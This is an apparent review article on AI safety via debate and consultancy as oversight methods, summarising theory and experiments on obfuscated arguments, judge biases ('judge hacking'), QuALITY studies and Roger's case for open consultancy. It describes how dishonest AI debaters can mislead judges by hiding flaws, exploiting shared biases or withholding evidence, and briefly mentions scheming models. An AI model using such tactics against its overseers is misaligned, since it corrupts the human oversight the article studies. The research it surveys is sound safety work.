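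Irving and colleagues tested debate without using language. Two agents argued about which digit a handwritten image showed by revealing pixels to an image classifier, which received no other input. Competition between the agents raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. A dishonest agent could pick misleading pixels but could not invent one. Irving and colleagues acknowledge how important this constraint is, noting that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody can ever show the coin. Lying is easier in a debate in words, because the judge often cannot verify what a debater asserts.

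*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tests something closer to lying, by comparing how well language models argue for positions they hold and positions they do not. The comparison matters because a debater assigned the wrong answer might believe it, and then it would not be lying. The models were more persuasive when they argued for their stated beliefs, which supports the central claim. But in pairwise comparisons, arguments that went against those beliefs scored higher on quality, particularly clarity and relevance. The questions were matters of opinion, so the study measures the disadvantage of arguing insincerely, and only indirectly that of defending a falsehood. On this evidence the honest side has an advantage, but a judge could not detect it by looking for the better-written case.

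### Flaws that neither debater can find

Optimal play has proved the hardest condition to meet. In the prime-counting debate, Bob can point to the false half only if he knows how many primes each half contains, and no computer could count them. Irving and colleagues assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described what happened when people with ordinary limits debated, mostly about physics problems.

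Changes to the debate rules blocked several tricks. A dishonest debater could, for example, make an ambiguous statement and later claim whichever meaning was more convenient. For AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and let the opponent question that copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the debate is now in dispute, so it has to settle on a meaning or contradict itself.

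They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest case might have 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, without either debater knowing which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, so there must be an error, but can't say where. If the judge has time to check ten steps chosen at random, there is a 90% chance that all ten will be fine. An honest case might also have 100 steps, all correct, and a dishonest opponent who insists that there is an error somewhere. The judge checks ten steps, finds nothing wrong, and has seen much the same debate as before, even though the right verdict is now the opposite.

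Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that it is not prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime and splits the claim into two statements, that the number has no prime factor below some chosen X and that it has none above X. At least one of these statements is false, but an honest debater who could always tell which would be able to factor the number. The same halving method worked for counting primes, but it fails here because the honest debater cannot tell which statement is false. Barnes and Christiano think a judge in this case might learn that showing a number is not prime is easy and finding its factors is hard, and so distrust arguments that depend on finding factors.

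Ordinary arguments contain no such clue. Barnes and Christiano describe a recipe for building an obfuscated argument for any answer, true or false. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then assumes the claim is true and uses it to support the answer. After many repetitions, a debater with a false answer has several false claims to build on, each of which sounds like something an honest person would say. Barnes and Christiano believe they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

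Honest arguments did not look very different. In the honest cases the researchers wrote out for comparison, less than half of the argument already contained about 30 sub-questions. Wherever the argument ended, the two sides disagreed by at most a few percentage points, such as 100% against 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side, which the researchers consider unreasonable to expect.

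This difficulty resembles the gap between detecting a flaw and stating it, but more turns do not help here because the honest debater has nothing further to state. An expert may be right to feel 90% confident in an answer yet be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater is limited to polynomial time, judges can essentially trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. This class is roughly NP with a judge who may also make random checks, so most of the gain from extra steps that the 2018 theorem seemed to offer disappears. Debate could still verify arguments too large for an unaided person, but perhaps only those that are small compared with the computation used to train the model.

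### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

The original theory of debate unrealistically assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) removes that assumption. According to Elasky and colleagues, its result is that the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, and a dishonest debater gains nothing from having exponentially more.

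Suppose two debaters disagree about the output of a program that takes a million steps. Both can run the program. If one misreports the result, the other can point to the first wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol extends this to procedures in which some steps require human judgment. (*Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), addresses how many such checks a debate needs.) The honest debater can always find the lie because it has carried out the whole procedure. But this assumes that there is a procedure people would accept and that the honest debater can complete it. If a model reaches the right answer by a kind of trained intuition, as in the hard cases that Barnes and Christiano describe, there may be no such procedure.

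Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, deals with obfuscated arguments more directly. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives a probability for each. The prover may then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that smaller claim. Under the older rules, a flawed argument could stand if neither debater knew where the error was. Here the estimator never has to say which claim is false. In the 100-step example, the estimator could rate every step as 99% likely. If the steps are independent, the whole argument then has only a 37% chance of being sound (0.99 to the power of 100). To recover, the prover would have to show that particular estimates are too low, which is difficult because the prover does not know where the error is either.

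The designers proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as the opponent has, provided that the argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion does not depend on very small changes in the estimated probabilities. When a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol may fail to establish it, but dishonesty still gives a debater no advantage. The method's usefulness therefore depends on the stability assumption more than its safety does.

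The stability requirement could still exclude many arguments. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano collected were long chains in which one error could undermine the conclusion, and the verdict could depend on the difference between 96% and 100%. Such arguments are the least likely to be stable. An oversight method that seldom accepts a lie but cannot confirm many difficult truths would be safe, but developers might not find it worth using. The proof cannot show how common such truths are, because that depends on the questions people want to ask.

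### Judges who err in predictable ways

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out what a convincing argument for the safety of a debate-trained system would need. It lists good human input among the things still missing, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments. All the protocols so far direct the debaters towards a final statement that a person can judge correctly, and if the person gets that statement wrong, better design of the earlier steps won't help.

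Irving describes debate as a shortcut through a huge computation. In principle, one could explore every branch of the argument and consult people at the end of each. Debate saves work by exploring only the branch the debaters choose. But the full computation could itself be unsafe. If people are systematically biased, even exploring every branch would give a wrong answer, and a perfect protocol would reproduce it.

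Letting debaters choose the branch can make the judge less accurate. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of statements picked at random. A dishonest debater needs only one line of argument that ends at a statement the judge gets wrong. In the notation used above, "there is a reply" becomes true if any reply fools the judge. Voudouris (2026) makes this argument about systematic errors in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, saying that debaters can steer towards the judge's "cognitive blind spots". In a later paper with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, he calls the problem "judge hacking".

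Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. If three jurors each have a 70% chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority will be right 78% of the time. But if a common misconception leaves each juror only 40% likely to be right on a question, the majority will be right just 35% of the time. Because juries correct individual lapses but amplify shared biases, a dishonest debater would look for biases that the jurors share. One worrying example, from Irving, is safety research done by AI, which many organisations plan to check using scalable oversight. People tend to be optimistic about new safety schemes, and a jury of safety researchers might well share that optimism.

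*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* looks for ways to strengthen the protocol, but claims only to reduce the problem, not solve it. It treats decisions such as whether to use counterarguments, when to consult a person, and how to train the judges as part of the underlying computation rather than the debate rules.

There is some direct evidence that presentation can sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. They rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for instance by adding jargon, padding or logical fallacies. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The manipulation shifted their verdicts towards the rewritten side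 by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four kinds of manipulation had a significant effect on its own.

The study is less damaging to debate than its title suggests. When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the manipulation. A real debater could have told the judge that a paragraph was padding or that a conclusion did not follow. This might have helped, because participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than the others (48% against 63%), but only 30% identified it. The researchers also kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one of six model judges, so 8.6 points is not an estimate of a typical rhetorical trick's effect. However, nobody had trained these debaters to win, and trained debaters might find stronger tricks.

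Judges were also much more accurate when the side telling the truth spoke first (63% against 41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, and the truthful side went first in only two of the four, so those two stories may have been easier to judge.

Human judges also make more ordinary mistakes. Michael and colleagues examined debates between human experts in which the judge chose wrongly, and attributed only 8% of these errors to rhetoric and style. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 25%, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before the honest debater could reply to the other's arguments.

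## Does debate help when the judge cannot see the evidence?

Much of the evidence about human judges comes from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. People who had read the whole story could answer the harder questions, but most people who had under a minute with it could not. This makes the set useful for studying oversight, with someone who has read the story as the expert and someone who hasn't as the judge. The judge cannot rely on general knowledge because the events are invented.

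Researchers ran four debate experiments on these questions between 2022 and 2024. In the two from 2022, human judges gained nothing from reading arguments. In the later two, they did about ten percentage points better with debate than with consultancy. The early debates were shorter, but that may not be why the results differed, because the later experiments also changed the speakers, the judges, the comparison, and whether the judge could see the story.

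### Debates with the story on the screen

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested debate with a single turn. They hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for one of two answers to each question, one right and one wrong. Each argument could run to 500 characters and include up to three short quotations from the story. Writers earned 50 cents when a judge chose a wrong answer they had argued for, but only 10 cents when a judge chose a right one.

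The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds for each question. They could see and search the whole story, but had too little time to read its 5,000 words. On some questions the judge had only the story, on others the story and both sides' quotations, and on others the story, the quotations and the arguments.

The quotations made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. On the largest group of questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with the arguments added too. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, those who said they had read the quotations were significantly more accurate than those who had not, but there was no significant difference for the arguments. Nearly a quarter said they mistrusted the arguments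 and ignored them.

Pilot tests with time limits of 60 and 120 seconds gave almost the same results, so the researchers doubted that time was the problem. They suspected that the arguments misled people because neither side had answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by having writers reply to the existing arguments.

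One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that had trapped a group of people. The right answer was to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The argument for the wrong answer was that masters who want undamaged captives are probably bounty hunters. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters and that the ship says, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you."

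The judges had a better chance this time because the researchers tried out 32 freelancers, kept the 16 who did best, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments, and could abstain if unsure. With the arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time on the first judgment and 72.2% on the second. With the story and quotations but no arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time on both. None of these differences was significant. The arguments also didn't help when the researchers changed the payments to encourage judges to abstain more often.

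Poor writing does not seem to explain the result. Raters who had read the stories gave the arguments and counter-arguments average marks above 7 out of 10. They also found that 90% of the counter-arguments for right answers, and 85% of those for wrong ones, clearly responded to the argument they attacked. However, no writer had to defend an argument after someone had attacked it.

### Human debaters and a hidden story

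Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, so the judge's first guesses were close to 50% for either answer. The speakers were also more practised. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them were undergraduates from New York University's debating team. The judge could question the speakers after each round and decided when to stop.

A scoring rule discouraged judges from prolonging a session just to see more of the story:

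score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds.

A judge who immediately gives each answer a 50% probability scores −1. A judge who asks for two extra rounds and ends up 90% sure scores about −0.25 if right and −3.4 if wrong, so the scoring heavily penalizes false confidence.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The average score was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy. Judges would have scored higher on average by saying 50% at the outset than by questioning a consultant.

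The evidence for the gap is only moderate. The researchers added consultancy in June 2023, about four months after they began collecting debates, so the mix of participants differed and they had more practice with debates. When the researchers adjusted for differences between judges, the gap was barely significant (p = 0.049).

Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Asking for it did little to help, because the consultant could claim that the story contained nothing in favour of the other answer, whereas an opponent in a debate could have quoted the evidence.

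Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4 took over as the speaker, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Consultancy improved because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can recognize a dishonest consultant by a badly told lie, but have no equally clear sign that a consultant is honest.

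GPT-4 was also a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human speakers did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges rated it 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, and rated human debaters 2.5.

### More persuasive models

Debate's advantage returned with a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran three-round debates on QuALITY, again with the story hidden from the judge. The two debaters wrote simultaneously in each round. Each had up to 150 words a round and a lone consultant had 300, so the judge read about the same amount in both formats.

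Human judges were right 88% of the time in debates, 78% in consultancies, and 60% with no help. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time, respectively. The 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so it is only a rough baseline. The gap between debate and consultancy is better supported, by 953 verdicts from 21 people on 47 questions, and debate also beat consultancy in every smaller trial that included both. Verdicts given with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were right 94% of the time.

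Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the speakers were. In their main method, a model wrote up to 32 versions of a speech. GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, read each version beside a one-line stand-in for the opponent's speech, and the researchers kept the version most likely to persuade it. A second method, in which a model criticised a draft and the debater revised it, worked less well.

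The researchers applied these methods to four models to produce 20 debaters of different strengths, then entered them in a tournament. Each pair of opponents argued both sides of every question, so neither gained an advantage from being assigned the easier answer. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 200-point lead means an expected win rate of about 76%.

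Debaters with higher ratings had a larger advantage when they defended the right answer, even though the selection of speeches did not directly reward truth. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, the judge was right more often if the debater was more persuasive. In consultancy, the judge became less accurate as the speaker became more persuasive. Human judges were also less accurate in debates between two lower-rated models than in those between GPT-4-Turbo debaters.

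This supports Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the conditions favoured the honest speaker. The speakers were chat models trained to avoid dishonesty, and they sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. A model more willing to lie might have been harder to beat. Khan and colleagues rewrote the models' instructions to make concessions rarer. They recommend QuALITY for debate research partly because its long stories usually contain something to quote in support of a wrong answer, so models concede less often than on other tasks.

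### Why the number of turns does not explain the change

The table sets the four experiments side by side, with accuracy for human judges.

| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Speakers | Length | Debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Whole story, 90 seconds | Freelance writers | One argument each | 68–72%, depending on the type of question | 72–74% with story and quotations |
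| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Whole story, 5 minutes per judgment | Freelance writers | Argument and counter-argument | 72% | 75% with story and quotations |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | Mostly student debaters | Judge decides, 2.7 rounds on average | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations only | GPT-4-Turbo | Three rounds | 88% | 78% with consultancy |

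The percentages in different rows are not directly comparable because the researchers selected their questions differently. More importantly, the comparison group changed. In 2022, judges in that group already had quotations chosen by both sides, so the experiments measured what arguments add to that evidence. In the later experiments, they had a consultant who quoted for one side only. Compared with consultancy, debate added both an opposing argument and the opponent's quotations, so it could produce better results even if the arguments themselves contributed nothing.

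More turns did not help in studies that changed little besides the number of turns. Judges in the two-turn study were no more accurate after reading the counter-arguments than before. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds with models as judges, and the judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. With further rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy held steady, while that of the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo fell markedly. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate in one-turn and two-turn debates between models trained for each length.

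The debates of Michael and colleagues cannot show whether extra rounds help, because the judges decided when to stop. A debate might have run long because the question was hard, so comparing long debates with short ones would mix the effect of extra rounds with the effect of difficulty. Many of the wrong verdicts came after a single round, but this doesn't show how often judges who stopped early were wrong, and they may have been right most of the time.

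Longer debates may still help in a way these tests would miss. Michael and colleagues point out that a debater who expects another round has a reason to avoid saying anything the opponent could expose. The writers in 2022 didn't have this reason, since nobody could question them after the final message. The possibility of a further round might make speakers more careful even if the judge never asks for one. Human judges might also make better use of extra rounds than the models did. Khan and colleagues surveyed 16 of their judges, and 44% said that more than three rounds would be useful.

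The judge's questions seem a less promising explanation. Khan and colleagues found identical accuracy in debates where the human judge could question the speakers and debates that the judge only read at the end. They had expected questions to help, because a judge can use them to direct the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

Judges' effort probably explains part of the difference between studies. The crowdworkers in 2022 typically answered within a minute, while Michael and colleagues hired judges by the hour and let them take as long as they liked. But the two-turn study also selected its judges and gave them several minutes, and arguments did not help them either.

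The skill of the speakers seems to matter more. Debate showed no advantage in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, which used GPT-4 as the speaker. It showed a clear advantage in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, which used GPT-4-Turbo and chose the best of 16 speeches for each turn. Both experiments used human judges who could not see the story, but they differed in their prompts, length limits and questions, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of skill.

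Access to the story is another likely explanation. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges in the 2022 studies learned as much from skimming the text as they could from the arguments, and so gave the arguments little attention. They say those judges had 90 seconds, but the limit in the two-turn study was five minutes, which makes their explanation more plausible for that study. A judge who doubts that there are bounty hunters in the story can search for the word, but has to rely on the debaters if the story is hidden.

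### Finding the passage or checking the argument

A debater who can read a story hidden from the judge can help by finding the right passage or by explaining what is wrong with the other side's reasoning. Only the second kind of help would carry over to tasks where the judge can see the evidence, such as the faulty list function.

The most direct evidence suggests that debate helps the judge by retrieving quotations from the hidden text, more than through its arguments. Khan and colleagues, who found that debate helps, ran their debates before a GPT-4-Turbo judge with quotations alone, with arguments alone, and with both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, and consultancy showed the same pattern. Adding arguments to the quotations made it easier for the speaker with the wrong answer to mislead the judge. Parrish and colleagues, who found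 no benefit from debate, had seen a similar tendency with human judges in 2022, when accuracy was highest with quotations alone and slightly lower once arguments were added.

People also seem to have relied on the quotations when the story was hidden. In the survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% of judges said they based their decisions mostly on quotes. The researchers attributed 67% of judges' errors in debates to the honest debater's poor choice of quotations. Often the debater had not used a line from the story that would have settled the question. In 74% of the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

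Khan and colleagues also tested debate with no text hidden from the judge. With GPT-4 as both debaters and judge, debate did worse than a single model answering alone on nine of ten standard benchmarks. GPT-4's arguments also did not improve the answers of a weaker judge, Claude 2. These models are now old, and they often gave up when they had to defend a wrong answer in such tasks, so stronger debaters might do better. Kenton and colleagues had mixed results without hidden information. Carro and colleagues note that Kenton's team also warned that verified quotations and private access to the text limit how well QuALITY can test the theory of debate.

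*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) takes the opposite view of hiding the story, arguing that a judge who sees only the transcript must decide on the quality of the arguments, so the outcome depends more on the debaters' reasoning. This is not convincing, because the transcript contains pieces of the story as well as reasoning, and the judge in the experiment by Khan and colleagues did better when it had those pieces without the arguments.

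The evidence the judge sees in these experiments depends on who chooses the passages. Human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, while two opposing debaters together revealed only 3.5%. Judges were still more accurate in the debates, so the advantage did not come from seeing more text. A dishonest consultant can quote at length from passages that look favourable and leave out the one that matters. If a debater does this, the opponent has every reason to quote the missing passage.

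The quotations also have to be genuine. Khan and colleagues used a program that compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified if the words matched, ignoring capitals and punctuation. They note that without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true. The check serves the same purpose as the ban on invented pixels in Irving and colleagues' image experiment. The opponent still has to expose quotations taken out of context, because the check does not catch them.

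An opponent can also help the judge assess claims that no quotation can prove. Suppose the judge of the alien-ship question could not see the story, and one debater said that it never mentions bounty hunters. The other debater has read the story and would almost certainly win by quoting a line about bounty hunters, so the failure to produce one is good evidence that there is none. In a consultancy, the lack of such a quotation could mean either that no such line exists or that the consultant is hiding it. Michael and colleagues suspect that this is why debaters needed less quoted text than consultants to persuade judges.

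This benefit depends on an informed opponent and on the judge knowing what each side has claimed, so judges who saw only a list of quotations would miss it. The model judge's results suggest that the loss would be small, or that the harm done by misleading arguments outweighs it, but people may weigh arguments better than GPT-4-Turbo did. A direct test would compare people who read only both sides' quotations from a hidden story with people who also read the arguments. Parrish and colleagues set up both conditions in the pilot for their two-turn study, where judges first answered without the story. But they used the pilot to choose judges and set a time limit, and did not report how accurate the judges were at that stage.

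## Is consultancy a fair comparison for debate?

Debate's ten-point leads on QuALITY were over assigned consultancy, in which half the consultants defend a wrong answer unopposed. Almost any procedure that gives the judge both sides should do better, so these leads may be weak evidence of debate's own merits. Kenton and colleagues, who made the same comparison on nine sets of questions, concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

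### How the score depends on who chooses the answer

Suppose the consultant defends the right answer on a share p of the questions. The judge accepts a share a of the right answers and rejects a share r of the wrong ones. Then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r.

In assigned consultancy, p is 0.5, so a fully trusting judge (a = 1, r = 0) scores 50%. If the same model could instead choose which answer to defend, and chose the right one 80% of the time, the trusting judge would score 80% without judging any better.

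Open consultancy also makes a more careful judge look better. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 30% of wrong ones. This judge scores 60% when the experimenter assigns the answers (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) and 78% when the consultant chooses them (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3). If the judge scored 75% with debate, the experimenter could report that debate beat consultancy by 15 points or lost to it by 3, depending on which type of consultancy they used.

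In open consultancy, the careful judge even does slightly worse than the trusting one. Out of 100 questions, the careful judge catches 6 of the 20 wrong answers but rejects 8 of the 80 right ones. When the consultant is usually right, doubting it can lower accuracy, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would prefer the trusting judge, who checks nothing.

### Roger's argument for open consultancy

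In *Open consultancy*, Roger argues that researchers should nevertheless use the open version as their baseline. He thinks it works even with a scheming model, one that behaves well in training to gain power later. His method does not rely on such a model being honest. The expert model picks a side and writes a justification, a non-expert judge estimates how likely that side is to be right, and the estimate becomes the expert's reward. After training, users skip the judge and take the side the expert picks.

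Suppose the best argument for the true answer to a question would lead the judge to give that answer a probability of 0.8, and the best argument for the false answer would lead the judge to give that one 0.6. In assigned consultancy, the judge sees only one of these arguments, finds the answer it supports more likely than not in either case, and so scores 50%. (A judge who knew that true answers usually reach 0.8 could treat 0.6 as a sign that the answer is false, but few judges are that well calibrated.) In open consultancy, a model trained to maximise its reward argues for the true answer because doing so gets a higher reward, regardless of which answer it would otherwise have given.

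Roger also claims that open consultancy can beat debate. Suppose that true answers are slightly more convincing on average, but that the judge's reactions to particular arguments vary in ways the expert cannot predict. If the standard deviation of each side's score is five times the average gap between the two scores, the true side wins a debate only about 56% of the time. A trained consultant would still choose the true answer every time, because arguing for it scores slightly higher on average over many questions.

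Another of his examples is a mathematical claim that only a long calculation can settle. A debater with an assigned answer has little reason to do the calculation in front of the judge, since half the time the result would favour the opponent. A consultant that is allowed to choose its side after calculating does best by doing the calculation.

Akbir Khan, first author of the QuALITY experiment with GPT-4-Turbo debaters, disputed these claims in a reply to the post. He saw no reason to assume that the truth is more convincing when the judge hears only one side. He said he could write plausible arguments that √3 is rational and that it is irrational, and that a judge in a consultancy might accept either, whereas a judge in a debate has to compare them. Roger leaves this comparison out of his calculation about erratic judges. He assumes that hearing two arguments together does not change how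 convincing each one is, which he admits is somewhat unrealistic.

The disagreement matters most when a falsehood is more persuasive than the truth. If the two probabilities were reversed, with 0.8 for the falsehood and 0.6 for the truth, the trained consultant would choose the falsehood and its users would always be wrong. With assigned consultancy, they would still be right 50% of the time. Roger answers that anyone who knew a question was like this should decide at random instead of consulting an AI. But people seldom know which questions are like this, particularly in subjects where they need an expert. His case for open consultancy therefore depends on the assumption that the truth is more persuasive than a falsehood to a non-expert who hears no reply.

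### What assigned answers are good for

A researcher from the earlier debate and consultancy experiments defended the even split in another reply to Roger. Those experiments were meant to measure how much useful information each procedure gives the judge. If a model is already right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising anything. That leaves little room for one procedure to do better than another. With an even split, a judge who always defers scores only 50%. The researcher added that nobody would want to use consultancy with an even split in practice.

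Assigning answers also lets researchers study deception before they have a deceptive model. A deceptive model might answer honestly on 99 questions and lie on the one that matters. If today's models chose their own answers, an experiment would contain hardly any deliberate lies, and a judge could score well without having to resist one. Experimenters can make sure the judge faces many lies by assigning wrong answers.

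Assigned consultancy only roughly imitates a deceiver. The experimenter chooses at random when the consultant lies, whereas a real deceiver would lie when it expected to get away with it. Michael and colleagues intended assigned consultancy as a worst case, but this random choice makes the judge's task easier than it would be against a real deceiver.

Open consultancy itself needs the assigned version to train the judge. If the judge learned during training that the consultant usually chooses correctly, it would give every answer a high probability, and the consultant would earn the same reward whatever it argued. Roger therefore proposes training the judge on randomly assigned answers, so that it scores each argument as if the consultant had not chosen its side.

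The researcher who defended the even split also thought open consultancy should be compared with open debate, in which a model likewise picks the answer it defends. Kenton and colleagues tested both pairs and added a baseline with no speaker.

### Debate against a judge working alone

Comparing debate with direct answering, where the judge model works unaided, avoids the dispute about who should choose the consultant's side. Any form of assistance should also beat this baseline, because a judge that does no better with a debate than without one could have ignored the debaters.

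Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Every question had one right and one wrong option. In three reading tasks, the speakers had an article that the judge could not see. One used QuALITY, another used yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and the third used graduate-level science questions, with an expert's explanation of the right answer as the "article". In five other tasks, nothing was hidden from the judge. These covered general academic knowledge, school mathematics written as short programs, logic puzzles, common misconceptions, and the same graduate-level science without the explanation. The ninth task used college-level questions about images, which everyone could see.

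Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, though only the last could read images. Sessions lasted three rounds. In debates, the debaters wrote four drafts for each turn and submitted the one they rated most persuasive.

Kenton and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy, both on the reading tasks and on the tasks that hid nothing from the judges. This extended the QuALITY result to mathematics, logic and general knowledge for the first time. Debate also did better on the image task, but they call the difference significant in the main text and not significant in an appendix.

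Against direct answering, the results were much less favourable. The table gives debate's effect on accuracy compared with the same judge answering alone.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden, text only | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
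| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

The middle column matters most for overseeing models that reason better than their judges. Kenton and colleagues put the most weight on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it had no stronger model to learn from. That leaves one null result and one small gain, for GPT-3.5. The gain's p-value of 0.037 is modest evidence because the researchers compared several judges on several kinds of task.

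Even the gains on the reading tasks are easy to explain, because a judge answering alone has to guess about an article it has not read. When the researchers gave judges the whole article and no debate, every judge did better than with any other procedure. Debate recovered part of the loss from not seeing the article. Like assigned consultancy, direct answering is therefore too weak a baseline when evidence is hidden from the judge, but it is a fair one when no evidence is hidden.

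The judges' mistakes often came from their own reasoning. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, had chosen wrongly. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the winner's argument. In 6 of the 12 debates about misconceptions, the dishonest debater had exploited ambiguous wording in the question. The researchers suspect that developers train models much more to answer questions than to judge debates, and that some training in judging would help. Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding either didn't change their accuracy or lowered it, perhaps because they then paid less attention to the speakers' better reasoning.

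More persuasive debaters did not solve the problem either. On the reading tasks, judges were more accurate when debaters had higher Elo ratings, as Khan and colleagues had found on QuALITY. On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, both Elo ratings and judge accuracy varied much less between debaters.

### When the speaker chooses the wrong answer

Kenton and colleagues constructed the open versions from existing sessions. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then kept the consultancies in which it had been defending the answer it now chose. In the debates, they treated the debater defending that answer as the one that had chosen its side. Gemini's choice was right on 88% of questions in the reading tasks, 84% in the text tasks with no hidden information, and 71% in the image task, so a judge who always believed the model would have achieved the same scores.

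Judges followed a consultant's wrong choice about as often as a right one. If the two rates were exactly equal, the judge would not be distinguishing right choices from wrong ones. For example, a judge who follows the consultant 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, scores 50% if the consultant is right half the time. If the consultant is right 84% of the time, the same judge scores 77% (0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1), solely because the consultant is right more often.

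Judges accepted the speaker's wrong answers much less often in open debate than in open consultancy, but they also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. Because the speaker was usually right, a small increase in the share of right answers rejected could cancel out a large increase in the share of wrong answers caught. On the reading tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy. On the other tasks, weaker judges were also more accurate with open consultancy, while the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either.

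Which result matters depends on what the verdicts are for. A person who wants as many correct answers as possible today has reason to prefer open consultancy, or to trust the stronger model. A developer who uses the verdicts as a training signal needs the judge to notice when the model is wrong. Debate did clearly better on that criterion, though the evidence comes from relatively few questions. With 128 questions per task, the model chose wrongly on only about 46 questions in the reading tasks, 102 in the text tasks with no hidden information, and 37 in the image task.

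Judges also caught wrong answers less often when the consultant had chosen them than when the experimenter had assigned them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because a model tends to choose wrong answers on harder questions, which the judge also finds hard, whereas assigned wrong answers fall on easy and hard questions alike. The invented example assumes that the careful judge rejects 30% of wrong answers under either rule, but such a judge would probably reject fewer in open consultancy.

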